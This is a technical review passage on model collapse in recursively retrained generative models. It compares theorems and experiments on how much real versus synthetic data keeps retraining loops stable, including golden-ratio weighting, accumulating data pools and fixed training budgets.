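Turgeman and Tirer describe the stability result as local, which is its most serious limitation. The theorem guarantees that the loop returns to θ* from some neighbourhood around it, but does not give the neighbourhood's size. Bertrand and colleagues speculate that further assumptions would let them relate that size to ε. In the population limit, the first model would already be θ*, apart from incomplete optimisation and rounding errors, so Theorem 1 is about recovery from small disturbances. It does not guarantee recovery from a first model far from θ*, such as one trained on too little data.

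Both published theorems also require q to be below 1. Bertrand and colleagues use this condition to show that each round has a single maximum near θ*. The eigenvalue argument doesn't need it, because A + λB curves downwards in every direction regardless of q. But anyone relying on the published conditions cannot calculate q for the networks in the experiments, because the experiments do not estimate ε, L or κ for any of them. Without those estimates, we can't tell whether the revised theorem requires 5 per cent real data or 60 per cent, or whether it gives any guarantee at all.

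The curvature assumption may be the hardest to defend for neural networks. Many networks allow parameter changes that leave the output unchanged, such as scaling up the weights of one layer while scaling down the next. The log-likelihood is flat along such a direction, so κ is zero and q has no finite value. These changes need not harm the loop in practice, because they don't affect the output. But the theorem, as stated, describes models with a unique best setting of their parameters, such as the bell curves for which Bertrand and colleagues verify their assumptions.

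The model must also generate faithfully. If it favours typical outputs, θ* no longer maximises the second term of the objective, and the loop converges to a different point. For the bell curve, if generation multiplies the variance by s = 0.9, a loop with two-thirds real data ends up with about 95 per cent of the true variance. Ferbach and colleagues find that selecting among the outputs also moves the end point.

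Bertrand and colleagues offer only a modest necessary condition, that λ must be finite. They argue that a bell curve trained only on its own output collapses. In the population limit that Theorem 1 assumes, however, the bell curve stays where it is. A finite λ is still necessary in that limit, because without real data the model never returns to the best fit.

### Limited data

Theorem 2 drops the assumption of unlimited samples. In its place Bertrand and colleagues assume that, near θ*, one round on a finite dataset lands close to where a round on unlimited data would have landed. The gap is at most an optimisation error plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of real examples. They concede that this is a relatively strong assumption, because results of this kind usually concern the loss and not the parameters themselves. Under it, after t rounds and with high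 probability,

distance to θ* ≤ (error per round)·(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^t) + ρ^t·(initial distance),

where ρ is a number below 1 that limits how much of an old error survives a round.

The initial error dies out, but every round adds a new one, and the sum in brackets measures how much these accumulate. It approaches 1/(1 − ρ). In the perfectly specified case ρ can be taken as 1 − h, so the multiplier is 1/h, which is 1.5 at two-thirds real data, 2 at one half and 6 at one-sixth. The model therefore stays near the best one without converging to it. The guarantee also loosens slowly with time, because the error per round contains √(log t). The proof requires the model to stay inside the neighbourhood where a round shrinks errors.

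For a bell curve, one can calculate how pessimistic this bound is. Suppose that the spread stays at its true value σ and that every round combines the same n real examples with λn new synthetic ones. The mean of the real examples misses the true mean by σ²/n in expected square, and the loop can't correct this miss because it never sees another real example. Around the real examples' mean, the model's mean wanders. Each round removes a fraction h of the old deviation and adds new variance of h(1 − h)σ²/n, so the deviation settles at a variance of (1 − h)/(2 − h) times σ²/n. The total is

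(σ²/n)·(3 − 2h)/(2 − h).

The first model, trained only on the n real examples, has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The loop's error is 1.25 times that at h = 2/3, 1.33 times at h = 1/2 and 1.45 times at h = 1/6, and it never exceeds 1.5 times, however small h becomes. Lowering h adds little error here because the loop keeps all the real examples and adds synthetic ones, and a larger synthetic set copies the previous model more accurately. An experiment that lowered h by removing real examples, with the size of the training set held constant, would lose this protection.

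### The image experiments

Bertrand and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and on the FFHQ faces, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They used two diffusion models, EDM and DDPM, and a flow model, OTCFM, which learns a smooth path from noise to pictures. For EDM they started from the published pretrained networks.

They tried ratios λ between 0 and 1, keeping all the real pictures in every round, and did a separate run with only generated pictures. Since a larger λ makes a larger training set, they fixed the number of pictures processed per round instead of the number of passes through the data. The model processed one million pictures per round for CIFAR-10 and 1.4 million for the faces, so it trained on each real picture 20 times per round with λ = 0 and ten times with λ = 1. They ran 20 rounds and tracked FID, precision and recall.

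| Loop | Outcome over the rounds |
|---|---|
| EDM on CIFAR-10, λ from 0 to 1 (h from 100% down to 50%) | stable at every ratio |
| EDM on FFHQ faces, λ below 0.5 (h above 67%) | stable |
| EDM on FFHQ faces, λ up to 1 (h down to 50%) | FID may diverge |
| Synthetic pictures only (h = 0), all models and both collections | diverges |

On the faces, the boundary falls exactly at the best-case limit in Theorem 1, but this is probably a coincidence. The 1/2 in the theorem comes from discarded minus signs, so there is no reason to expect it in a real loop, and the same kind of model on CIFAR-10 remained stable at λ = 1. More plausibly, limited data and incomplete training add an error in each round, and more of it accumulates as the share of real data falls. The experiments cannot separate these causes.

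The evidence on the faces is also less clear-cut than the boundary suggests. The paper's opening figure shows faces from a loop with half real and half synthetic data, which Bertrand and colleagues judge similar in quality to those from a model retrained on real data alone. Both findings can be true, because FID compares the statistics of tens of thousands of pictures and can drift while a handful of samples look fine. For EDM, precision fell and recall rose over the rounds at every λ, so the output was changing even in runs that count as stable. In the experiments, "stable" means that the score curves did not diverge within 20 rounds. This is weaker than the return to the best model guaranteed by Theorem 1, and nobody can check that return directly because θ* is unknown for these networks. The researchers did measure how far the parameters moved from those of the initial network, and they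 moved further in loops without real pictures than in mixed ones.

Smaller tests gave similar results. A diffusion model trained on points from eight separate clusters, with no real data after the start, produced almost only points near the cluster centres after 100 rounds. It did not collapse when trained on equal numbers of real and generated points. On a dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, the distance between the flow model's output and the true distribution levelled off on average over 50 runs when λ was 0.5 or 1, and diverged without real data.

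The sweeps cover a real-data share of zero and shares from 50 to 100 per cent, but none between zero and 50, where the revised theorem becomes interesting. They therefore don't show whether a loop at 17 per cent would remain stable. They also contain no text, and so no political or moral content.

### Whether the human data must be fresh

Bertrand and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Alemohammad et al.'s claim that a loop needs fresh real data. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) credits both Bertrand et al. and Gerstgrasser et al. with finding that a high enough share of real data keeps a loop stable. Grouping them is misleading, because the error in Gerstgrasser et al.'s accumulating loops stays bounded even as the real share falls towards zero.

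Theorem 1 can't settle the dispute over fixed versus fresh data because it assumes unlimited samples. With that many samples, the original dataset fully describes the true distribution, so a newly collected one would be identical to it. The case for fixed data therefore rests on Theorem 2, which makes a strong assumption, and on the image experiments.

The two groups' experiments also differ in ways that favour Bertrand and colleagues. Alemohammad et al. trained a network from scratch in every round, whereas Bertrand and colleagues continued training from the last checkpoint, which retained what the model had learned from real pictures. At h = 1/2, the from-scratch digit generator got worse, the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 generator held steady and the fine-tuned face generator showed signs of drifting. The real share was the same in all three, so it cannot by itself explain the different outcomes.

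The disagreement is partly about what counts as stable. In the bell-curve calculation with fixed real data, the error grows by up to half and then levels off. The early rounds would count as disordered under Alemohammad et al.'s definition, but Bertrand et al. would call the loop stable because it stays near the best model.

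## The best weight on fresh real data and the golden ratio

In the bell-curve calculation, any positive share of new human data in every round keeps the error bounded, so a developer who collects such data mainly needs to decide how much it should count relative to the synthetic data. *Golden Ratio Weighting Prevents Model Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025, *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*) works out the best weight for a loop that trains each round on n fresh real examples and m synthetic ones from the latest model, weights the two groups separately, and discards all earlier batches. When the groups are equally large, the long-run error is lowest with a weight of about 0.618 on the real data, but the loop remains stable well below that weight.

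### Deriving 0.618

Suppose the model only has to estimate the mean of a bell curve with variance σ², and that n = m. Each round's estimate is w times the mean of the real batch plus 1 − w times the mean of the synthetic batch. Let V(t) be the expected squared error of the estimate in round t. The real batch's mean has an error of σ²/n. The synthetic batch's mean inherits the old model's error and adds a sampling error of its own, so

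V(t) = w²·σ²/n + (1 − w)²·[V(t−1) + σ²/n].

A fraction (1 − w)² of the old error survives each round. The error therefore settles at

V = (σ²/n)·[w² + (1 − w)²]/[1 − (1 − w)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w² + w − 1 = 0, whose positive root is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

One can also derive the best weight without calculus. With errors measured in units of σ²/n, the developer has two independent estimates of the same mean, one from fresh data with error 1 and one from synthetic data with error 1 + V. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error. This puts a weight of (1 + V)/(2 + V) on the fresh data, and the combined estimate has an error of the same size. Once the loop has settled, the error stays the same from round to round, so V = (1 + V)/(2 + V), or V² + V = 1. The best weight and the resulting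 error are therefore both 0.618. The golden ratio appears only because the two batches are equally large.

| Weight on real data, w | Long-run error, in units of σ²/n |
|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 0.618 (the best weight) | 0.618 |
| 0.5 (plain pooling) | 0.667 |
| 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.89 |
| 0.1 | 4.32 |

The formula of He and colleagues gives the same values. Synthetic data lowers the error whenever w is above 1/3, and at the best weight it helps as much as 62 per cent more real data would. Any weight between 0.5 and 0.75 gives an error within 8 per cent of the lowest, so pooling equal batches of real and synthetic data increases the error only slightly.

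### What the synthetic data contributes

A model's output contains nothing about the true mean that the model didn't already have, so it may seem odd that this output could improve the next model. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, prove a general version of this objection. If a round's new data depend on the true distribution only through the old data, in a way that the developer knows, then for every estimate based on the new data there is one based on the old data that is at least as good. This estimate is the average of the new one over all the synthetic datasets that the old data could have produced. By Jensen's inequality, the averaging cannot raise the expected loss if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped).

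In the loop that He and colleagues study, synthetic data helps because the developer no longer has the old data. At w = 0.618, the latest real batch makes up 61.8 per cent of the estimate, the one before it 23.6 per cent, the next 9.0 per cent, and so on. The synthetic examples carry the earlier batches forward, but add noise. If the developer passed the old model's mean directly into the next round, the error at the same weight would be 0.447, so sampling synthetic examples adds 0.171 to the error. He and colleagues point out that the weighting amounts to penalizing moves away from the previous model. In a problem this simple, a developer could apply that penalty without generating any data.

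Keeping all the real batches works much better than using a fixed weight. The error after T batches is σ²/(nT), whereas with a fixed weight it never falls below a floor. Keeping just the previous batch along with the new one gives an error of 0.5σ²/n, compared with 0.618σ²/n for the best-weighted loop, and using ten batches gives 0.1σ²/n. To match B real batches, the loop would need B(B − 1) synthetic examples for every real one in each round, which is 2 for B = 2 and 90 for B = 10.

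He and colleagues acknowledge the floor and attribute it to the rule that old data must be discarded. They also show that a developer who knows the number of rounds, T, in advance and generates enough synthetic data can choose the weight to bring the error down to about (σ²/n)·log(T)/T, which nearly matches the error from keeping all the data.

Discarding the data therefore needs a reason. He and colleagues cite California's privacy law, which they say lets users limit how long a platform keeps their personal information. But the synthetic data is useful here because it preserves information about the deleted records, and a strict deletion rule might forbid that too. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, add that old data can become unreliable as the world changes. This is a weaker justification for these results, because the theorems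 in both papers assume that the true distribution stays the same.

### Unequal batches

He and colleagues write k for the number of real examples per synthetic one, so k = 1/λ and h = k/(1 + k). The best weight for any k is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2,

and the long-run error at that weight is w*·σ²/n. Synthetic data helps whenever the weight on real data is above k/(k + 2), which equals h/(2 − h). Plain pooling sets w = h and so always clears this bar. The table shows the error for different real shares, with the number of real examples per round held at n.

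| Real share h | Best weight w* | Error at the best weight | Error under plain pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| 67% | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| 50% | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.526 |
| 1% | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.503 |

Weighting makes almost no difference when most of the data is real, but a great deal when most is synthetic. Under pooling, the error never falls below half the error from training on the fresh real data alone, however many synthetic examples the developer adds, because they reduce the total weight on the new real ones. At the best weight w*, each real example counts 1/w* times as much as a synthetic one, which is 1.6 times with equal batches and about 10 times when 1 per cent of the data is real.

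The best weight on real data falls from row to row because the synthetic data grows while the number of real examples per round stays the same. The falling weights therefore don't mean that a loop needs hardly any human data. The formula also assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that the model generates faithfully. If the synthetic data has a bias that more data doesn't remove, the best weight on it tends to zero as the dataset grows.

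### Cases with a true minimum

He and colleagues define model collapse as a long-run expected squared error that stays above some positive constant however large the samples are. For the mean, any fixed weight above zero avoids collapse, because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The spread of the bell curve is less forgiving. For any given number m of synthetic examples per round, the expected squared error of the estimated variance is finite only if

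w > 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)).

The condition comes from the square of the random factor S/(m − 1) in the purely synthetic loop, which averages (m + 1)/(m − 1), slightly more than 1. Giving real data weight w multiplies the inherited part of the squared variance by a further (1 − w)², and the error settles only if the product of the two is below 1. The minimum weight is about 9.5 per cent with 10 synthetic examples per round, 1 per cent with 100 and 0.1 per cent with 1,000. Below this minimum, rare runs with enormous variances make the average error infinite, although a typical run may look normal.

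This minimum applies to the weight and depends on the number of synthetic examples, so it doesn't imply a required share of human data. In practice it is negligible, because developers generate far more than 1,000 examples.

Bakshi and Chakraborty give an example that does have a minimum share of real data. The model class contains only two bell curves, both with a variance of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 1. The true distribution is the first, but the loop starts at the second. With unlimited samples, the average of the training data in the next round is 1 − h, and maximum likelihood picks the curve whose centre is nearer to that average. It therefore picks the wrong curve in every round if h is below one-half, and the right one in the first round if h is above one-half.

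No developer uses a class of only two curves, but the example shows why the guarantee that Bertrand and colleagues proved near the best model does not extend to every starting point. Near the best model, each round can correct a small part of the error, but a two-curve class doesn't allow small corrections, so a share of real data that is too low corrects nothing. Bakshi and Chakraborty attribute the failure to the class not being convex, meaning that it doesn't contain the mixtures of its members. Neural networks don't generally form convex classes either, but that alone doesn't show that a large network could get stuck in this way.

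### Regression, distributions and census records

He and colleagues extend the formula to generalised linear models, a family that includes linear regression, logistic regression (for yes-or-no outcomes) and Poisson regression (for counts). The same best weight applies under two assumptions. First, the inputs of the synthetic examples come from the true distribution, so the model generates only the responses. Second, the sample size grows to infinity for a fixed number of rounds before the number of rounds grows, so the theorem does not guarantee what happens at a given finite sample size after thousands of rounds.

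They also analyse a model that stores a weighted list of examples and resamples from it. Their error measure, the Cramér–von Mises criterion, is the average squared gap between the model's cumulative distribution and the true one. As w approaches zero, the long-run error approaches 1/6 whatever the batch sizes. This is the average error of a model that produces a single value over and over, so the error on this measure stays bounded even when all variety has gone. With large batches the best weight is again w*.

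The simulations agree with the theory. With 100 real and 100 synthetic examples per round, He and colleagues tried weights on the real data from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.02. The error was lowest close to 0.62 for bell curves, regressions and the resampling model. In a second set of runs, where real data made up roughly 1 to 16 per cent of the examples, the best weight outperformed pooling in every kind of model.

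Their test on real data used the Adult dataset, 48,842 census records often used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They fitted a logistic regression to the whole dataset and treated its coefficients as the truth, then ran 100 rounds with 500 real and 500 synthetic records each. They did the same for the distributions of education, marital status and type of employer. The error was again lowest with a weight near 0.618 on the real data. The real batches add up to 50,000 records, more than the dataset contains, so some records must have appeared more than once. Because the fitted regression serves as the truth, the test also provides little evidence about what happens when a model can't represent the real pattern.

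### More parameters than data

The formulas so far assume plenty of data per parameter, but large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. Garg and colleagues study this case in linear regression with p coefficients and n examples, where γ = p/n is above 1. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data perfectly. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, and gradient descent often finds the same set even without an explicit penalty on large coefficients.

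The inputs stay the same in every round. For each of them, the developer collects a fresh real response and the previous model generates a synthetic one, with random noise of the same variance σ². The next model fits the weighted average of the two. Every input has one response of each kind, which is the case k = 1. In the limit of large n and p, if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the long-run error is

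σ²·c(w)/(γ − 1) + b·(1 − 1/γ),

where b is the sum of the squared true coefficients and c(w) is the same function as before, [w² + (1 − w)²]/[1 − (1 − w)²]. Only the first term depends on w, so the best weight is again 0.618. Garg and colleagues prove this for correlated inputs too, as long as the variances in all directions stay between fixed positive limits.

The second term doesn't depend on the weight or the number of rounds. With more coefficients than examples, the inputs give no information about some directions of the coefficient space, and new responses to the same inputs don't change that. Only the responses are fresh here, whereas He and colleagues collect entirely new examples in their loop.

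In one simulation, Garg and colleagues used 200 examples, 400 coefficients and b = σ². For σ² = 1, the formula gives a long-run error of 1.5 with real data only and 1.118 at the golden-ratio weight. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, so even the best weight can produce a model that does worse than predicting zero.

Ridge regression addresses this by adding a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Garg and colleagues prove that the best weight is then between 0.5 and 1 in three settings:

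- inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance;
- true coefficients that are random, small and spread over all inputs;
- a "spiked" pattern, in which the inputs vary more in one direction than in all the others.

The best weight on real data tends to 0.618 as the penalty vanishes and to 1 as it becomes very large, and it rises with the signal-to-noise ratio. By the inverse-error argument, the weight is (1 + V)/(2 + V), where V is the old model's variance. A penalty reduces V, and the weight falls to one-half as V goes to zero. But the penalty also introduces a bias, because each synthetic response comes from coefficients that it has already shrunk, and this bias raises the weight. In simulations with very noisy responses, the best weight came close to 0.5.

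Garg and colleagues interpret the lower limit as showing that developers should favour real data. But that limit depends on having equal numbers of real and synthetic responses. In the table for unequal batches, the best weight on real data is 0.282 when 10 per cent of the responses are real.

The weight can also change from round to round. The best sequence starts at 1 and continues 2/3, 5/8, 13/21, ratios of Fibonacci numbers that approach 0.618. It visibly improves on a fixed weight only in the first round. Most of the simulations ran for only five to ten rounds, but the error settled within a few. The formulas predicted the error closely, even for one kind of correlated input that breaks their assumptions. All the simulated data came from linear models, so the tests confirm the algebra but don't show that the weight carries over to a neural network.

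The result also depends on how the real data arrives. If every round reuses the original responses, the factor c(w) becomes 1/[w(2 − w)], which is smallest at w = 1. The variance is then 17 per cent higher with the golden-ratio weight than with the real data alone, and 33 per cent higher with equal weights. If every round has new inputs, the untested directions change and the weight also affects the bias. If only some inputs receive a fresh real response, while the model supplies the rest and training pools everything, collapse is unavoidable for some ranges of γ, even though new human data arrives every round.

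### Pooling without knowing the source

Developers often cannot weight real and synthetic data separately because they don't know which is which. Bakshi and Chakraborty study this case for a simple language model that estimates the probability of each possible next word in a given context. Each round draws its examples from a mixture with a fraction h of fresh human text, and the model counts all examples equally. Let R(0) be the expected squared error of the first model, which trains on real text only. With the same total number of examples N in every round, the error settles at

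R = R(0)/[1 − (1 − h)²·(N − 1)/N].

For large N this matches the earlier result for the mean of a bell curve, and at h = 1/2 the error is about 1.33·R(0). The loop never does better than the first model. He and colleagues find that the pooled loop at h = 1/2 beats training on real data alone, with an error of 0.667, but they compare the same loop with a different baseline. Bakshi and Chakraborty compare it with a model trained on N real examples, while He and colleagues compare it with one trained on only the N/2 real examples that the loop receives. Pooling therefore gives a lower error than discarding the synthetic half, but a higher error than replacing that half with real text.

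Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that if the total amount of data instead grows without limit from round to round, the error goes to zero for any real share that stays above some positive level. The model therefore recovers the true distribution even though nobody has labelled which examples are real. However, at h = 10 per cent, a loop whose dataset grows slowly needs about five times as many examples as an all-real dataset to reach the same accuracy.

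The share of real data can even shrink, if it does so slowly and the dataset grows fast enough. For example, it is enough for the share to fall in proportion to 1/t while the total grows in proportion to t², where t is the retraining round. The number of new human examples per round then still grows in proportion to t, so a fixed supply of human text would not be enough.

The recursion in their proof holds for each word separately, so we can use it to work out what happens to rare content. Suppose a position appears in 1 per cent of human texts, and we treat it as one of the model's possible outputs. With 1,000 real examples, the model's estimate of that share has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. In a pooled loop with 100 real and 900 synthetic examples per round, the standard error settles at about 0.7 points. The position's share still averages 1 per cent over many runs,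 but in any one round the model may give it almost no probability or about twice its true share.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small GPT-2-style language model on film plot summaries from Wikipedia, the only human-written prose in the three studies. They started with 1,000 summaries and measured perplexity on 500 held-out ones. With synthetic text only, perplexity rose sharply. Their account of the mixtures contradicts itself. They describe one condition as three-quarters fresh text but then give the fresh share as 0.25, and they list the condition with a shrinking fresh share both among those that did not improve and as the one that did. The experiment therefore doesn't support any particular share.

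## One original human dataset in a growing pool

The golden-ratio weight assumes that people supply new data in every round. Suppose instead that people produce only the first dataset, a model generates each later batch, and the developer keeps everything. If all batches are the same size, the t-th model trains on t batches, one of which is human, so its real share is h = 1/t. That share is 10 per cent for the tenth model and 1 per cent for the hundredth, and it eventually falls below any minimum above zero. Several theorems nevertheless show that the error stays bounded, at a level that depends on how many human examples the developer started with. These theorems cover error from limited samples. A model that distorts its data in the same way every round still drifts, although much more slowly than if the developer discarded the old data.

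### The regression argument

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove their bound for linear regression with d coefficients. The first model fits n real examples. In each later round, the latest model produces new responses for the same n inputs, with random noise of variance σ² added, and the next model fits all the responses collected so far. Because the inputs repeat, this fit is simply the average of the fits to the separate batches. The newest batch reproduces the old model plus noise, so it moves the average by only 1/t of the noise:

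ŵ(t) = ŵ(t−1) + e(t)/t,

where ŵ(t) is the t-th model's set of coefficients and e(t) is the error that the noise in a single batch would cause on its own. The noise in different rounds is independent, so the expected squared errors add up:

error(t) = σ²d/(n − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

The first factor is the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. The sum tends to π²/6, about 1.645, so the error never rises more than 65 per cent above its starting level. If each batch instead replaces the last, every round adds its full noise, and the t-th model has t times the first model's error.

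The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that there are at least d + 2 examples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran the comparison on small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories. In each round they generated a synthetic collection of the same size. The loss on held-out stories rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also model output, and probably more uniform than human writing.

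A diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules gave a similar result. It started from 40,000 shapes, and its loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation. An image model did worse. This was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, trained on the CelebA collection of celebrity faces. Its error kept rising under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Martínez and colleagues, in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

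### The number of human examples sets the bound

The figure of π²/6 depends on equal batches, but the result behind it doesn't. Take the mean of a bell curve with variance σ², starting from n human examples. Suppose a round adds m synthetic examples and brings the pool to N examples in total. The new batch makes up m/N of the pool, and its average misses the old model's mean by σ²/m in expected square, so the pool's mean moves by

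(m/N)²·σ²/m = σ²·m/N²

in expected square. This is less than σ²·(1/(N − m) − 1/N), the drop in σ²/N as the pool grows. Adding up these drops over all rounds gives at most σ²/n, however large or small the batches are. The first model's own error is also σ²/n, so the total never exceeds 2σ²/n.

This bound does not depend on the human share of the pool. A loop that starts with 1,000 human examples produces a model at least as accurate as one trained once on 500 human examples, even after the pool has grown to a billion and the human share has fallen to one in a million. With equal batches, the 500 rises to about 608. Doubling the original human dataset halves the bound.

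The same calculation applies to how often any particular item appears in the pool. For a position that 1 per cent of human texts express, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 human texts, and it rises to at most about 0.4 points however many equal synthetic batches are added. The position also cannot vanish from the pool, because no texts are removed. Similarly, in Le's word-counting experiment, the loop that kept all past data lost no rare words.

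Adding model outputs to the pool can't restore what the original human sample missed. A position that one text in 1,000 expresses is absent from about 37 per cent of samples of 1,000 texts. If the original sample lacks it, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data will never generate it. The size of the original sample therefore affects both whether a rare item enters the pool at all and how far its share can drift afterwards.

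### Bell curves, kernel densities and a fine-tuned language model

In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan and colleagues extended the comparison to three more settings, all of which Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse.

The first was the bell curve, in 1 to 100 dimensions, with 10 to 1,000 samples per round, 100 rounds and 100 random seeds. Under replacement, the fitted mean wandered away and the spread collapsed. Under accumulation, both settled quickly. For one dimension, Kazdan and colleagues also derive the limits exactly:

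- expected variance → σ²·sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)
- expected squared error of the mean → σ²·(1 − sin(π/√n)/(π/√n))

The limits of the expected variance and of the mean's expected squared error add up to σ². The new samples come from the fitted curve, so on average they leave the pool's variance around the old mean unchanged. The expected squared shift in the fitted mean is σ²(t−1)/(nt²), where σ²(t−1) is the previous model's variance. The variance around the new mean is smaller by that amount on average, so the mean's expected squared error grows by as much as the variance shrinks. In the long run the curve keeps 84 per cent of its variance with 10 samples per round and 98 per cent with 100.

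The second setting was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of width b on every data point and averages the bumps. To generate an example, the model picks a data point at random and adds noise of standard deviation b, so its output is always slightly more spread out than its training data. Kazdan and colleagues tested this on four standard two-dimensional patterns: clusters, circles, crescents and a spiral. They scored each round by the negative log-likelihood of held-out real points, which is lower when the model assigns those points higher probability. The score rose quickly under replacement and stayed fairly stable under accumulation. For some patterns and sample sizes, it fell under accumulation because bumps that started too narrow widened towards the best width.

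In theory, though, the kernel model gets worse without limit even when the data accumulate, provided the width stays fixed. Kazdan and colleagues prove this and describe the rate as too slow to matter in practice. The population limit shows how slow it is. Under replacement, each round adds b² to the variance of the output, which makes 100b² after 100 rounds. Under accumulation, round t adds only b²/t, and the total is

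b²·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t).

The total added variance is about 5.2b² after 100 rounds and 14.4b² after a million. It grows without limit, unlike the sum of 1/t² in the regression. Sampling errors are random, so they partly cancel and only their squares add up, whereas the widening goes in the same direction every time. Shrinking the width in proportion to the fifth root of 1/(tn) as the pool grows keeps the total finite. Practitioners already do this when they fit the width to the amount of data.

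Narrowing is the more relevant danger for language models, because developers often sample in a way that favours typical output. Suppose a bell-curve model generates data with 90 per cent of its own variance. In the population limit, the variance of a pool with equal batches is multiplied by 1 − 0.1/t in round t. The tenth model keeps 82 per cent of the true variance, the hundredth 66 per cent and the millionth 26 per cent, and the variance tends to zero. A loop that holds the real share at 10 per cent levels off at 53 per cent instead. The growing pool keeps more variance for roughly 900 rounds and less from then on. The share of human data therefore matters for this kind of error, and a large original dataset doesn't help.

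An experiment of ordinary length would be unlikely to detect such a drift. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled their story models at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.3, where a lower temperature favours more probable words, and with accumulation, the loss did not rise at either. Any drift was therefore too small to raise the average loss in the rounds they ran.

The third setting was fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, Nvidia's instruction-following dataset. The first model trained on about 12,500 examples. Under replacement, each later model trained on the same number of examples, all generated by its predecessor, and loss on real test data climbed from round to round. Under accumulation, each round added about 12,500 synthetic examples to the training set, and the loss did not climb in the same way. According to the *Collapse or Thrive*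 abstract in the conference proceedings, models remained stable under accumulation in all three settings, although the share of real data approaches zero.

### A fixed training budget

Kazdan and colleagues tested a fixed-budget variant in which each model trains on a random subset of the growing pool. They ran it in the same three settings, as well as in linear regression and in small language models trained on TinyStories. The loss rose faster than with the full pool and usually levelled off at a higher value, but it rose more slowly than under replacement. The conference abstract gives a more cautious description of this variant, with slow, gradual degradation instead of a plateau.

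One can calculate the plateau for the mean of a bell curve. With n examples per batch and a budget of n, subsampling adds nearly σ²/n to the expected squared error of each model's mean. Part of this error enters the pool through the model's next synthetic batch. The table gives the expected squared error of the model's mean in units of σ²/n, for large n.

| Model | Real share of the pool | Replace | Train on the full pool | Train on n examples from the pool |
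|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10% | 10 | 1.55 | 2.65 |
| 100th | 1% | 100 | 1.63 | 2.90 |
| Limit | 0 | no limit | 1.64 | 2.93 |

If each model trains on 1,000 examples, the hundredth trains on about ten human examples, but its error is still less than three times the first model's. The error stays this low mostly because the synthetic examples come from early models as well as late ones, and so preserve what those models learned from the human data.

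Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated a harsher case in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, and keeping the old batches still helped. They modelled a single context in a language model, where training just counts how often each possible next token follows, and trained on only 10 examples per round. When those examples came only from the latest model, or from a fixed number of recent models, the loop eventually produced one token over and over. A larger window of recent models only delayed this. When the examples came at random from all earlier generations, including the original data, the distance from the first model levelled off quickly, and only one of 100 runs of 500 rounds collapsed to a single token. A collapsed model can also recover in this version, because the pool still holds the other tokens.

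### Separating the number from the share

In an accumulating loop, the number of human examples stays fixed while their share of the data falls, so the loop alone can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share. Kazdan and colleagues tried to separate them in a single round of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on HelpSteer2, generated 100,000 responses from it and discarded those longer than 512 tokens, which left 55,000. They then fine-tuned the model on many mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones, and measured the loss on real test data.

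Taken alone, the number of real examples, entered as one over its square root, explained 59 per cent of the variation in loss (R² = 0.59). The share of real examples, entered as its logarithm, explained 34 per cent. Adding either quantity to the other improved the prediction, with p-values below 10⁻²³, so the share has an effect of its own.

The effect of synthetic data changed at about 1,024 real examples. At or below that number, adding a little synthetic data lowered the loss, and the best amount was also close to 1,024 examples. Above it, more synthetic data almost always raised the loss. The best real share therefore depends on how much human data there is:

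| Real examples | Best number of synthetic examples | Resulting real share h |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 1,024 | about 11% |
| 512 | about 1,024 | about 33% |
| 1,024 | about 1,024 | about 50% |
| 4,096 or more | almost always none | 100% |

No single share of human data suits both a developer with 128 examples and one with 4,096. Synthetic data did a lot of harm in the larger case. Kazdan and colleagues report that, above the turning point, purely real datasets did better than mixtures containing ten times as many real examples. In their discussion, they claim only that removing all synthetic data sometimes helps more than doubling the real data.

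The two R² values are weaker evidence than they appear. They depend on the range of mixtures and on the form each quantity takes in the calculation, and Kazdan and colleagues chose to use the logarithm of the share after looking at the data. The synthetic responses also came from a model already fine-tuned on HelpSteer2. If that model had seen the full dataset, a mixture with 128 real examples benefited indirectly from thousands of others. A developer who had only 128 examples would have a weaker generator, and synthetic data would probably help less.

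The experiment also tests whether the developer would do better to discard the synthetic data, a question the bound on the loop leaves open. In the bell-curve loop with equal batches, a developer who trains only on the human data keeps the first model's error of σ²/n, while one who trains on the full pool ends at 1.64σ²/n. Keeping the synthetic data makes sense in that case only if the developer cannot tell it apart from human data or needs it for another purpose.

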